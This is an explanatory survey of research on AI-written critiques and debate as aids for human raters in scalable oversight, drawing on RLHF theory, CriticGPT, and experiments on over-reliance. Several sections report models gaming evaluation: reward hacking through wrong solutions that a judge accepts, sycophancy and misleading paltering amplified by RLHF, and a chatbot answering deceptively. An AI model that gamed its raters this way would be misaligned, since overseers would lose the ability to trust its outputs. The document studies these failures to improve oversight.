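# AI-written critiques and debate as help for human raters judging persuasive AI outputs

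## What problem are AI-written critiques and debate meant to solve?

AI-written critiques and debate are meant to help people judge the output of AI models. With critiques, an AI model called a critic writes down the flaws it finds in another model's output, and a person reads its comments before scoring that output. In debate, two AI models argue for opposing verdicts, and a judge decides between them. Both methods belong to the field of scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems on tasks that a person cannot easily check alone. Researchers at OpenAI proposed debate in 2018, and another team there trained and tested critics in 2022.

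AI-written critiques and debate are mainly meant to help raters, the people who score AI outputs, often to produce training data. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that oversight of AI still ultimately rests on human judgment, while the outputs people have to evaluate grow longer and more complex with each generation of models. Developers train on the scores, so the next model can learn to make errors that raters regularly miss.

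### How ratings become a training signal

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, on many such choices to give any answer a numerical reward r. In the widely used Bradley–Terry version, the probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). The developers then adjust the original model until its answers get high rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

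In RLHF, information about whether an output is true comes only from the raters. If they cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF trains models merely to sound truthful, as *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) puts it.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when RLHF makes a flaw more common. Their main case is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief, but the theorem covers any flaw. In the idealised form of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is how hard the training pushes towards reward, then rescales the results to add up to one. A flaw becomes more common exactly when answers with the flaw have a higher average e^(βr) than answers without it.

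Suppose a model summarises a thirty-page history of a town, which says the bridge opened in 1878. One in five of the model's summaries gives the year as 1887, and the rest say "the late 1870s", which is vague but right. Hurried raters like an exact year and choose the wrong summary in 73% of comparisons, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1. Training then raises the share of summaries with the wrong date from 20% to 40% with β = 1, and to 65% with β = 2. If the raters had chosen at random, the gap would be zero and the share would stay at 20%, so training makes an error more common only when the error comes with something raters like.

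Experiments show the same divergence between approval and quality. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses earned the evaluator's top mark, an increase of 48% on the baseline. On one benchmark, all four forms of misleading language that the study counted also became more frequent, including unverified claims and paltering (true statements chosen to mislead). In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) replaced the rater with an AI judge and trained a stronger model on mathematics problems, where a program could compare each final answer with a reference. Without a critic, the reward kept rising, but the share of correct answers peaked at about 73% and then fell as the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns higher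 scores by exploiting errors in the scoring instead of doing the task better. Wen and colleagues (2025) had earlier found that RLHF can also make wrong outputs more convincing.

A persuasive output here means one that a judge is more likely to accept, whether or not it is true. An exact year and a confident tone add as much credibility to a false summary as to a correct one, and a model can learn to use both without aiming to deceive. Persuasiveness is a problem because the judge has to work harder to notice when a confident summary is wrong.

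### Four ways to reach a verdict

The experiments on critiques and debate compare four arrangements. As an example for each, a rater has the thirty-page history, the summary with the wrong date, and ten minutes to decide whether the summary is accurate.

In **direct judgment**, the rater has no adviser. She catches the error only if she reaches page 19, where the history gives the year, and thinks to compare that year with the summary.

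In **critique-assisted rating**, the rater also has a critic's comments. In one, the critic writes that the summary dates the opening to 1887 but page 19 gives 1878. She can check this by looking at a single page. Other comments may waste her time, such as a complaint that the summary leaves out the architect, and some may be false. If the critic misses the wrong date, the rater may assume the dates are correct because no comment mentions them.

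In **consultancy**, a single adviser argues for one verdict, and the judge can ask it questions. Suppose the experimenters have told the adviser to defend the summary. It quotes a real sentence from page 4, that the bridge "opened to carts free of toll" in 1887. No one else is there to mention page 19, so the judge has to find the truth through her own questions. Experimenters usually assign the adviser the wrong verdict half the time. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which a non-expert faces a single expert who may be unreliable. They also gave the adviser twice the length limit of a debater, so that judges could read as much argument per round in consultancy as in debate.

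In **debate**, a second adviser argues that the summary is wrong and quotes a sentence from page 19. The first adviser must explain that sentence away, perhaps by claiming that it refers to an older footbridge, and the second can reply that the history mentions no such footbridge. After a few rounds, the rater only has to decide what one sentence refers to, instead of assessing a summary of thirty pages.

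Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, warn that consultancy is probably an easy baseline for debate to beat, because the adviser is wrong so often by design. An ordinary assistant may well be right much more than half the time. Debate can therefore beat consultancy and still leave the judge no better off than with no adviser, so comparing debate with direct judgment is a harder and more informative test.

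### The hypotheses behind the help

The case for critiques assumes that a person can evaluate a critique more easily than the original task. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) make this assumption in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* and give the example of software bugs, which take less work to verify than to find. In the bridge case, a rater may have to read the full history to find the error but only one page to check it.

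The assumption can fail when nobody can describe the flaw in a way that a rater can check. Saunders and colleagues distinguish a model's ability to recognise a poor answer from its ability to explain to a person why it is poor. People, for example, can tell cats from dogs at a glance but struggle to say how. If a model can recognise flaws that it cannot explain, its critiques will leave them out, and training on the assisted ratings may still favour outputs that only look good.

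Debate adds an opponent and further turns to critique. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game in which two agents see a question, each state an answer, and then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the winner, and one agent's gain is the other's loss. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", because a liar must keep the whole story consistent with every fact the opponent might raise, while the opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. If the claim holds, the best strategy for both agents is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

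"AI safety via debate" illustrates the method with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the passport will not arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Because each reply addresses the one before it, the judge follows a single line of argument without seeing every consideration for and against every destination. But a debate that stops too early can leave the judge with the wrong answer. In this example, the judge may feel sure of Bali after the second statement and equally sure of Alaska after the third.

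In this original version, the debaters choose their own answers, and both may defend the same one. Most experiments assign opposing answers, so one side always has to argue for a false one. This directly tests whether the honest debater wins, but it provides less evidence about which answers a model would choose to defend.

AI-written critiques and debate are closely related. Saunders and colleagues describe a two-step debate in which one model answers, another writes a critique, and a person accepts the answer if and only if the critique is not a good one. In their account, training on ordinary human ratings rewards outputs in which people find no flaw. Training on ratings made with a critic's help rewards outputs in which people still find no flaw, and two-step debate rewards outputs that attract no critique people consider valid. The pressure to persuade remains in all three, since a person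 still gives the verdict, but with a critic or debate, a model also looks for weaknesses in the output.

Irving and colleagues wrote that whether lying is harder than refuting a lie has to be tested in each setting. They supported the idea with an analogy to complexity theory, in which debate lets a limited judge settle far harder problems than it could alone. But they noted that people might fall short of that ideal judge. Someone may dismiss the better argument because it contradicts what they already believe, and a long debate may be impossible to follow even if each step is easy to check. The debaters also need to be about equally strong, because a much stronger one could tell lies that its opponent cannot refute. Irving and colleagues conceded that training a model to be as convincing as possible sounds much like training it to deceive. They replied that other reinforcement learning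 can also teach a model to fool whatever scores it, and that debate at least rewards an opponent for exposing the attempt.

### Scoring the judge

To test these hypotheses, experimenters need cases where they know the truth, so they use questions with an answer key or outputs with planted flaws, which are errors added on purpose. Accuracy is the share of the judge's verdicts that are right. A false positive is a wrong output that the judge accepts, and a false negative is a correct output that the judge rejects.

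Accuracy alone can hide a drop in the error-catching rate, which matters most for oversight. Shi and colleagues define this rate as the probability that people are correct given that the AI is wrong, and point out that assistance can lower it while overall accuracy goes up. In the invented example below, a rater judges 100 summaries, 80 of them correct, first alone and then with an assistant that mostly makes her more willing to accept summaries.

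| | Alone | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Correct summaries accepted | 64 | 76 |
| Correct summaries rejected (false negatives) | 16 | 4 |
| Wrong summaries accepted (false positives) | 10 | 15 |
| Wrong summaries rejected | 10 | 5 |
| Accuracy | 74% | 81% |
| Error-catching rate | 50% | 25% |

Accuracy rises by seven points even though the rater catches half as many errors as before, because most summaries were correct to begin with. A persuasive output has the same effect, since it makes the rater more likely to accept a summary whether or not it is correct. A rater who rejects everything catches every error but is useless, so a high error-catching rate means little without the number of false negatives, the correct summaries she rejects. Some researchers therefore use a single figure that draws on all four counts. In the 2026 study, Kenton and colleagues chose the Matthews correlation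 coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have no relation to the truth. In the table it rises only from 0.27 to 0.28, so the assistant has made the rater more lenient but not noticeably better at telling correct summaries from incorrect ones.

A judge is well calibrated if 70% of the verdicts given with 70% confidence turn out right, and likewise at every other level of confidence. Michael and colleagues measured miscalibration with the expected calibration error. They sorted verdicts by confidence into bands ten percentage points wide and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. A judge who is always certain and right three times out of four has an error of 0.25. Calibration is useful because a developer can send low-confidence verdicts to a second rater, while a confident mistake is likely to go straight into the training data.

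### AI models in place of human judges

Many experiments have no human judge. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues used AI models as judges instead, to reduce cost and work faster. Their study made about five million model calls across nine tasks, a scale out of reach for most experiments with people. The judges were usually weaker than the debaters, to imitate a person supervising a more capable AI.

Some evidence supports using AI judges in place of human ones. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) examined ratings of debate speeches and found that some AI judges agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another, though strong AI judges tended to give lower scores than people did. But agreement on the quality of a speech is weak evidence about whether a person and a model would be persuaded by the same false argument. An AI judge may also have seen the source text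 or the question in its training data, in which case it can answer from memory and the debate adds little.

Experiments with AI judges can underestimate how much debate helps people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compares human and AI judges on the same kind of debate. Debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41% to 58%. Among the AI judges, one leading model improved significantly, but several others showed no reliable change. This may be partly because the leading AI models, when the researchers gave them no beliefs to adopt, already had about 85% or more of the answers right before the debate.

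AI judges are also worth studying for their own sake, because developers now use them to supply training rewards directly, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). An experiment with an AI judge tests the kind of judge RLAIF uses, but it can only help predict how human raters would perform. Kenton and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a key uncertainty is whether people will be able to follow and accurately judge a superhuman AI's arguments.

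## Do AI-written critiques help raters find errors?

A rater who reads a critic's comments may list more flaws, find more true flaws, or reach a more accurate verdict, and any one of these can happen without the others. Suppose a critic makes three comments on the bridge summary: the date is wrong, the architect is missing, and the river is wrong. The comment about the river is false. A rater who copies all three lists three flaws but finds only two true ones, and only the wrong date matters much. Her verdict improves only if she would otherwise have accepted the summary. If she copies comments as readily when a summary is correct, she may wrongly reject it.

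In experiments, raters who see AI-written critiques list more flaws and often find more real ones. The evidence that they reach more accurate verdicts is much weaker.

### An early test with planted flaws

Saunders et al. (2022) trained a language model to summarise a single aspect of a text and to critique such summaries. For example, one critique corrected a summary that set a story in a medieval kingdom instead of a video game.

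Raters then received summaries of texts that were roughly 1,500 to 3,000 words long and wrote down as many different flaws as they could find. They had no time limit but were told to read only as much of the text as they needed. In half the conditions, they also saw up to eight critiques from the model, sorted by how helpful the model predicted each would be. They could adopt a critique with a click and then edit it.

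The summaries came from the model, from a person who did the task honestly, and from the same person writing a deliberately misleading version. Each kind was shown with and without critiques, which made six conditions, and a different rater handled each condition for any given question. The misleading version had to contain a serious flaw that readers would need a long time to find, such as contradicting an obscure detail or omitting an important fact. The writer also recorded the flaw.

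Raters listed about 50% more flaws when they saw the critiques. They found fault with 78% of the model's summaries, up from 54% without help, and their average rating of those summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. They took most of the flaws they listed from the model's critiques, and edited only 15% of the ones they took. The largest increases were in minor flaws and omissions. In an earlier trial, raters listed 0.74 flaws per summary without help, 1.06 with four critiques and 1.31 with eight, and spent about six minutes in each case.

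A false critique that convinces a rater affects all these figures as a true one does, lengthening the list, adding to the share of faulted summaries and lowering the rating. The summaries had no answer key, so Saunders and colleagues could not tell a true critique of a poor summary from a misleading critique of a good one. For the misleading summaries, the writers knew of at least one real flaw and could check whether a rater had reported it. They also judged whether each of the raters' other criticisms was valid.

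| Misleading summaries | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Raters reported the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of criticisms that the writer judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Invalid criticisms per summary (calculated from the two rows above) | 0.23 | 0.39 |

The rise from 27% to 45% is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. It is the only result in the study based on comparing raters' criticisms with deliberately planted flaws, and it shows that at least some of the extra criticisms were true. The validity figures are weaker evidence because they depend on one person's opinion of each criticism. They also imply that raters listed more invalid criticisms as well as more valid ones. Even with eight critiques to choose from, raters missed more than half of the planted flaws.

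Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but warned that the gains for raters might not carry over to harder tasks. Their raters needed at most about ten minutes per summary, so critiques could help them only a little.

### A subtle bug in a file check

Two years later, another OpenAI team built CriticGPT, a critic from the same family of models as GPT-4, and tested it mainly on Python code from ChatGPT's training data (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*).

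One of their examples shows how subtle an error in such code can be. The task is to write a function that opens a file only if it is inside the folder /safedir. ChatGPT's solution converts the requested path to its full form, then uses startswith to check that the path begins with "/safedir". Because startswith only compares characters, the check also accepts files in other folders whose names begin the same way, such as /safedir2.

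| Requested path | What the code does | Is that right? |
|---|---|---|
| /safedir/notes.txt | Opens the file | Yes |
| /etc/passwd | Refuses | Yes |
| /safedir/../etc/passwd (a disguised route to /etc/passwd) | Refuses, because the full form is /etc/passwd | Yes |
| /safedir_other/keys.txt | Opens the file, because the path begins with "/safedir" | No |

A rater who tries the first three paths will conclude that the code works, and the third may persuade her that the programmer was careful. CriticGPT flagged the check as insecure because an attacker could use a folder with a similar name or a symbolic link (a file that redirects to another location). It recommended commonpath, a function that finds the longest folder path two paths share. A check using commonpath would refuse the request for /safedir_other/keys.txt, because the only path it shares with /safedir is "/".

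The comment is correct and useful, but the command it recommends solves only the problem of similar names, not that of symbolic links. A link inside /safedir that leads elsewhere would still pass, because the code never resolves the link. CriticGPT also flagged that the function opens files only for reading and that its error messages might reveal sensitive details. McAleese and colleagues note that it overstated how serious these issues were. The rater therefore still has to pick out one real security hole from a list in which every item sounds alarming.

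### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

The training works like RLHF for a chatbot, except that people rate critiques instead of answers and usually know of a bug that a good critique should mention.

1. A contractor edits a piece of ChatGPT's code to plant a subtle bug, then describes the bug as if she had found it in a code review. She also checks that an existing critic misses it in at least one of three attempts, although the team did not enforce this rule strictly.
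2. The same contractor compares four critiques of the altered code, three from AI models and one based on her own description. She scores each critique on whether it catches the planted bug, overlooks other serious problems, includes trivial complaints or invents problems, and she rates its overall quality.
3. The researchers fit a reward model that predicts the contractors' overall rankings.
4. They train the critic by reinforcement learning to write critiques that get high scores from the reward model.
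5. When the critic reviews new code, a search procedure produces many candidate critiques and selects one.

Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better when they had no known bug to look for, and they agreed more when they had a planted one. Critics trained without planted bugs performed much worse, although GPT-4, not people, judged that comparison.

McAleese and colleagues compared CriticGPT with contractors from the pool that rates ChatGPT's answers. These contractors had a median of five years' Python experience, could run the code and took about fifty minutes per review. CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than they did, and so did ordinary ChatGPT with a suitable prompt. Raters preferred the AI critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. The contractors wrote shorter reviews and sometimes did not know the software libraries involved. CriticGPT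 also had an advantage on this test because most of its training examples contained the same kind of bugs.

The team also tested critiques of naturally occurring bugs, which ChatGPT had made and an earlier rater had noticed. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons, and to ChatGPT's in 63% as well. OpenAI attributed the preference over ChatGPT partly to CriticGPT making fewer trivial complaints and inventing fewer problems. The natural bugs were milder and easier to find than the planted ones. More importantly, a person had already caught all of them, so the test could not show whether CriticGPT finds the natural errors that raters miss.

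The most relevant result for critique-assisted rating comes from teams of a contractor and CriticGPT, in which the contractor started with the AI critique already filled in and could delete, edit or add comments. Raters preferred the teams' critiques to those of unaided contractors in 60% of comparisons and found them more comprehensive. The teams' critiques were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own, but they included fewer invented bugs. Unaided contractors invented the fewest. Contractors in the teams often deleted comments and less often added their own, so their main contribution was to remove bad comments.

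### Completeness against invented flaws

A critic that makes more comments is more likely to mention both real bugs and bugs that don't exist. McAleese and colleagues found that the models that reported the most nonexistent bugs also tended to catch the most real ones.

Their search procedure lets developers choose a balance without retraining the critic. It forces the critic to quote a piece of the code and comment on it, samples four continuations, keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, and then forces another comment. After four rounds there are 28 candidate critiques. The procedure selects the one with the highest value of

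reward score + b × number of comments,

where b is a bonus that the developer sets. Suppose a short critique has two comments and a reward score of 1.0, while a long one has five comments and a score of 0.4 because some of them are doubtful. With b = 0.1, the short critique wins by 1.2 to 0.9. With b = 0.3, the long one wins by 1.9 to 1.6.

McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would produce the best training data, because testing each setting would have meant collecting ratings and training a new model, which was too expensive. They also pointed out that a critic can remove some human biases but introduce consistent errors of its own, which training could then amplify.

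Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a later OpenAI critic that reviews code for working programmers. They judge a comment by its expected value:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

If a correct comment saves an hour, checking each comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten, then a comment with a 50% chance of being correct saves 20 minutes on average. One with a 10% chance loses 8 minutes, and the break-even point is about 21%. The team accepted missing some real bugs to reduce false alarms, because people stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. For the automated checks that help train a code-writing model, they instead tried to catch as many errors as possible. Critique-assisted rating falls between the two, since a false alarm takes up a rater's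 time but a missed flaw can earn the model a reward.

When Trębacz and colleagues gave the AI reviewer access to the whole code base and let it run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. In use at OpenAI, 52.7% of its comments led the code's author to make a change. This suggests that many comments were useful, but an author may also act on a mistaken comment, and the figure does not come from a comparison with unaided reviewers.

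AI-written critiques can lead raters to report more problems without finding more of the important ones. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 developers reviewed small programs with planted problems, ranging from duplicated code to logic errors. Developers who started from a GPT-4 review reported 11.8 problems on average, compared with 7.7 for those who started without one. But the median review in both groups contained half of the planted problems. The extra problems were mostly minor, and starting from the GPT-4 review saved no time.

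The GPT-4 reviews already contained 42% of the planted problems on average, so the developers who used them added few of their own. They kept 89% of the problems GPT-4 had listed and mostly commented on the same lines of code. In a third condition, the researchers gave developers a review that listed every planted problem and presented it as AI-written. These developers usually reported all the planted problems. Tufano and colleagues suggest that reviewers should write their own comments before they see the AI's.

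Critiques did help raters find more planted flaws in misleading summaries. One likely reason for the difference is that unaided raters found only 27% of the flaws in the summaries, while the unaided developers found about half of the flaws in their task, slightly more than GPT-4 did. A critic helps little when it mainly repeats what the rater would have found and draws her attention away from other flaws.

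### From flaws to verdicts

RLHF uses the rater's final verdict, not her list of flaws, and Saunders and colleagues first set out to measure how accurate that verdict was. Raters compared answers with or without critiques, and the researchers treated the combined judgment of five unaided people as the correct verdict. Human-written critiques improved accuracy significantly, but model-written ones produced only small gains that could have been due to chance. The design also needed much more labelling to show any effect, so the team dropped it and asked raters to list flaws instead.

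The answer key in that design is wrong if all five people overlook the same subtle error, and an assisted rater who spots the error then counts as mistaken. The method is therefore least reliable for subtle errors, which are the ones raters most need critiques to find.

McAleese and colleagues came closer to testing verdicts when they rechecked ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless". Most of these answers did not involve code. CriticGPT reviewed many of them, and when it reported a problem, a person rechecked the answer with the critique at hand. In 24% of these cases, the person judged the problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without critiques, 6% got a similarly poor rating.

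The critiques clearly changed verdicts, and some of the problems were probably real. But the two percentages measure different things, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, and those answers may already have been worse than average. No answer key showed that the lower ratings were right, and a persuasive but false critique would also have raised the 24%.

The same team also ran an experiment with an answer key. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming problem, one that passed a set of automatic tests and one that failed, with a critique of each. They had twenty minutes to pick the correct solution and could not run the code. The critiques did not significantly improve their accuracy. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic was at a disadvantage, because they had generated many solutions to find pairs that were hard to tell apart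 but only one critique per solution. They used an early critic without the search procedure, so the result is weak evidence about current critics, which can run code and spend much longer on a review.

More recent experiments also have answer keys. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) gave university graduates multiple-choice questions in mathematics and English that were too hard for most of them. The graduates answered without help, with two AI answers to compare, or with two AI answers and two AI critiques of them. The AI was the small or the large version of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model.

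| Human accuracy | Alone | With AI answers | With AI answers and critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, small model | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% |
| Mathematics, large model | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% |
| English, small model | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% |
| English, large model | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |

Most of the improvement came from seeing the AI's answers. With 64 questions per set, the critiques added two, one and five correct verdicts in the first three rows and lowered the count by two in the last. Such small differences could easily be due to chance. In a parallel experiment with human-written answers and critiques, the critiques raised accuracy in all five subjects, by 1.6 to 8.1 percentage points. Saunders and colleagues had seen the same contrast between human and AI critiques in their abandoned design. Both teams used models that are weak by current standards, so the contrast may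 not hold for critiques from newer models.

Even a correct assessment helps only if the rater acts on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated teaching videos and could revise their ratings after consulting an AI judge's assessments, some of which contained planted errors. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and only 10% of the correct assessments, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. Yet they revised 21% of their ratings when the assessment was wrong and 17% when it was right. Many ratings may have needed no revision, but the similar rates suggest that noticing errors had little influence on which ratings the experts changed.

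The form of the help also affects accuracy. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked raters to fact-check sentences written by Google's Gemini models. They focused on 280 sentences that an AI fact-checker was unsure about. The fact-checker was right on only about 60% of these, while unaided raters were right on 69.3%. Different groups of raters saw different parts of the fact-checker's output. Showing raters its reasoning, verdict and confidence, in any combination, did not significantly improve accuracy, partly because raters followed the fact-checker when it was wrong. Only showing them search results together with quotations from web pages made a significant difference, raising accuracy to 73.3%. In the bridge example, this would be like showing the rater the sentence on page 19 without telling her what to conclude from it.

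Jain and colleagues then combined AI and human verdicts on the full set of 1,918 sentences, using the AI's verdict where it was confident and the majority vote of several raters where it was not. The combined verdicts were right 89.3% of the time when the raters worked unaided and 91.3% when they had the search results and quotations, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. In this test, AI help made the verdicts more accurate, but the help was evidence rather than written criticism.

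The gain did not last into a later round, by which time many raters had practised the task and their unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the uncertain sentences, the search results and quotations no longer helped significantly, and raters who saw the fact-checker's full reasoning, verdict and confidence did worse than those who had no help.

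## What happens to raters when the AI assistant is wrong?

When an AI assistant is wrong, raters often accept its advice, even on items they would have judged correctly alone. Researchers call this over-reliance. It may not show up in overall accuracy, because the AI's advice usually helps when it is right.

### How an average can hide lost corrections

Shi and colleagues measured both effects in 2026, using 35,613 judgments from 416 online raters on 3,957 items. Depending on the item, raters judged whether a chatbot's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse a task, or which answers to a factual question were true. Three people judged each item in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the human verdict.

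Raters worked alone or with one of two kinds of help. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 offered up to three candidate answers, each with a short reason, shown in random order and without the model's confidence. In the second, Gemini 3 Flash broke the task into subtasks, answered the ones it was confident about and left the others to the rater. As with a critique, raters had to decide when to trust what an AI had written, but neither kind of help was a critique or a debate, because no AI looked for flaws in an answer or argued against it.

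| Accuracy of human verdicts | Alone | With candidate answers (Sonnet) | Alone | With subtasks (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Items the AI got wrong (error-catching rate) | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Items the AI got right (calculated from the published figures) | 76.2% | 83.5% | 77.6% | 89.1% |

The two "alone" columns describe the same human verdicts. They differ because Sonnet and Gemini made different errors.

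When Sonnet answered the items itself, it got 34.7% wrong and 65.3% right. Overall human accuracy is the average of the human scores on these two groups, weighted by their size:

- Alone: 0.347 × 36.7 + 0.653 × 76.2 = 12.73 + 49.76 ≈ 62.5
- With candidate answers: 0.347 × 20.6 + 0.653 × 83.5 = 7.15 + 54.53 ≈ 61.7

Unaided raters were right on about 504 of the 1,373 items that Sonnet got wrong, while assisted raters were right on about 283, or 221 fewer. On the items Sonnet got right, assisted raters gave about 189 more correct verdicts, so the net loss was only 32 correct verdicts out of 3,957. With Gemini's subtasks, overall accuracy rose by two percentage points, although the share of errors that raters caught fell by two-fifths.

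A developer cannot treat these gains and losses as equal, because a human verdict improves on the AI's own answer only on items where the AI is wrong and the person is right. With candidate answers, such items fell from 12.7% to 7.1% of the total.

Shi and colleagues also tested a rule that keeps the AI's answer unless the rater is more confident than the AI. The rule removed most of the benefit of assistance, because it usually chose the AI's answer on the items where assistance had helped. On items the AI got wrong, the combined verdicts were still 7.2 points less accurate when raters had candidate answers than when they worked alone. With subtasks, they were 1.7 points less accurate, a difference that could be due to chance.

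The comparison is observational. The researchers ran the conditions as separate studies, with no record that they assigned raters at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. "Items the AI got wrong" refers to the model's own answer, not the advice raters saw. On two datasets, the model could search the web when answering but not when assisting, so it could answer correctly and still give bad advice.

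Error-catching also dropped when raters' verdicts were counted individually instead of in groups of three. With all eight datasets weighted equally, accuracy on items the AI got wrong fell by 12.6 points with candidate answers and 10.8 with subtasks. The effect on overall accuracy varied much more across datasets. Each kind of help raised it by over 30 points on a small dataset about bias and fairness, while candidate answers lowered it by 26.3 points on questions that call for a web search.

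### How raters come to accept a wrong answer

In one item, a user asked a chatbot which statement about eating disorders fitted the user's demographic group, and the chatbot chose an answer that assumed the user was male. When the user then asked about their gender, the chatbot replied that it had no information. The answer key labels this reply deceptive because the chatbot had just relied on a guess about the user's gender. All three unaided raters agreed. Sonnet's candidates included both this reading and the view that the chatbot had told the truth, and two of the three assisted raters chose the latter.

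When Sonnet's preferred candidate was wrong but another on the list was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time in the deception dataset and 16% of the time in a dataset about which of two chatbot replies a user preferred. Raters could not see which candidate Sonnet preferred, but its reasons may have swayed them. The wrong answers to these items may also look right to both people and AI.

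Gemini's subtasks were supposed to leave the uncertain parts of a task to people. But in the dataset on cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions the rater had no blanks to complete, so raters mostly reviewed the model's work.

Subtasks could mislead raters even when the model could answer the question correctly. In one question, raters had to name a Danish film director whose birth year fitted two clues. Gemini's own answer was right, but raters saw only its three subtasks. Each subtask started from a different name that Gemini had filled in, and each ended with a different wrong director.

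The robot tasks show how over-reliance could reduce safety. On detailed plans that the robot should have refused, unaided raters were right 89.7% of the time. Accuracy fell to 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with subtasks, while accuracy on safe plans rose.

### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

Earlier research had found more encouraging results for people working with an imperfect AI. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman and colleagues let participants chat with a model about difficult questions. They answered more accurately than either people or the model alone. Bowman and colleagues suggested that the participants' questioning helped, for example when they cross-examined the model or asked it for specific facts.

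In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the transcripts and found little sign of this on exam questions that test factual knowledge. Participants who ended with a correct answer had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who ended with a wrong one. In a replication with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Accuracy in the original study was highest when participants did not consult the model. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest.

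A rater who answers the questions she knows and copies the AI on the rest can outscore both herself and the AI working alone, without any skill at judging AI output. Suppose she knows the answers to 30 of 100 questions, and the AI is right on 60, with its errors spread evenly. She answers her 30 correctly and copies the AI on the other 70, of which 42 are right, for a total of 72. She also catches 12 of the AI's 40 errors, because those 12 are on questions she knows.

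If a later model answers 90 questions correctly, including all 30 that she knows, the same strategy scores 90, no better than the AI alone, and she catches none of its ten errors. The strategy works only while the rater knows answers that the model gets wrong, so it gives less oversight as models improve.

The transcripts do not prove that participants worked this way, because hard questions would lead to longer conversations and more wrong answers even if talking to the model helped. But the strategy would also explain why Recchia and colleagues found no link between the number of messages and accuracy on a second task, about long stories. In that task, participants had only five minutes per question and could not read the whole story, so they rarely knew an answer in advance.

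### Seeing arguments for both answers

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which participants could not rely on their own knowledge. They gave 192 online participants four difficult two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. Participants could chat with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that was already old when the results came out. The researchers told them it was usually, but not always, right. When the researchers had put the questions to the model directly, it had answered exactly three of each participant's four questions correctly.

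Half of the participants first read two arguments by the model, one for each answer. This resembles a debate with one turn per side, except that participants then questioned the model.

Participants were right 55% of the time before the chat and 71% after it. They would have reached 75% by accepting the model's direct answer every time. Those who had read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, but reading the arguments did not significantly increase how much participants improved during the chat. A possible £6 bonus for good questioning made no significant difference either.

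However, participants who had read both arguments were more accurate on the questions that the model got wrong (p < 0.001), without a matching loss on the questions it got right. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs replication, but Kenton and colleagues saw a similar gain on wrong answers with AI judges in 2024.

A likely reason is that the second argument made participants less willing to adopt the model's answer. Recchia and colleagues measured this in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability a participant gives to the model's answer. The average rise was 1.07 for participants who had read both arguments and 1.60 for the others. Someone who started at 50% would end at about 74% with the smaller rise and 83% with the larger. Because the model was usually right, this caution made the final probabilities of those who had read both arguments less accurate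 overall.

Each participant had one question that the model got wrong, and 72 of the 192 participants answered it correctly. Recchia and colleagues read those 72 conversations and found that in 20, GPT-3.5 had switched to supporting the correct answer during the chat. In 40, the participant had noticed the model contradicting itself or had pieced together the answer from what it said. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would not work against a model that consistently holds a false belief or deceives competently.

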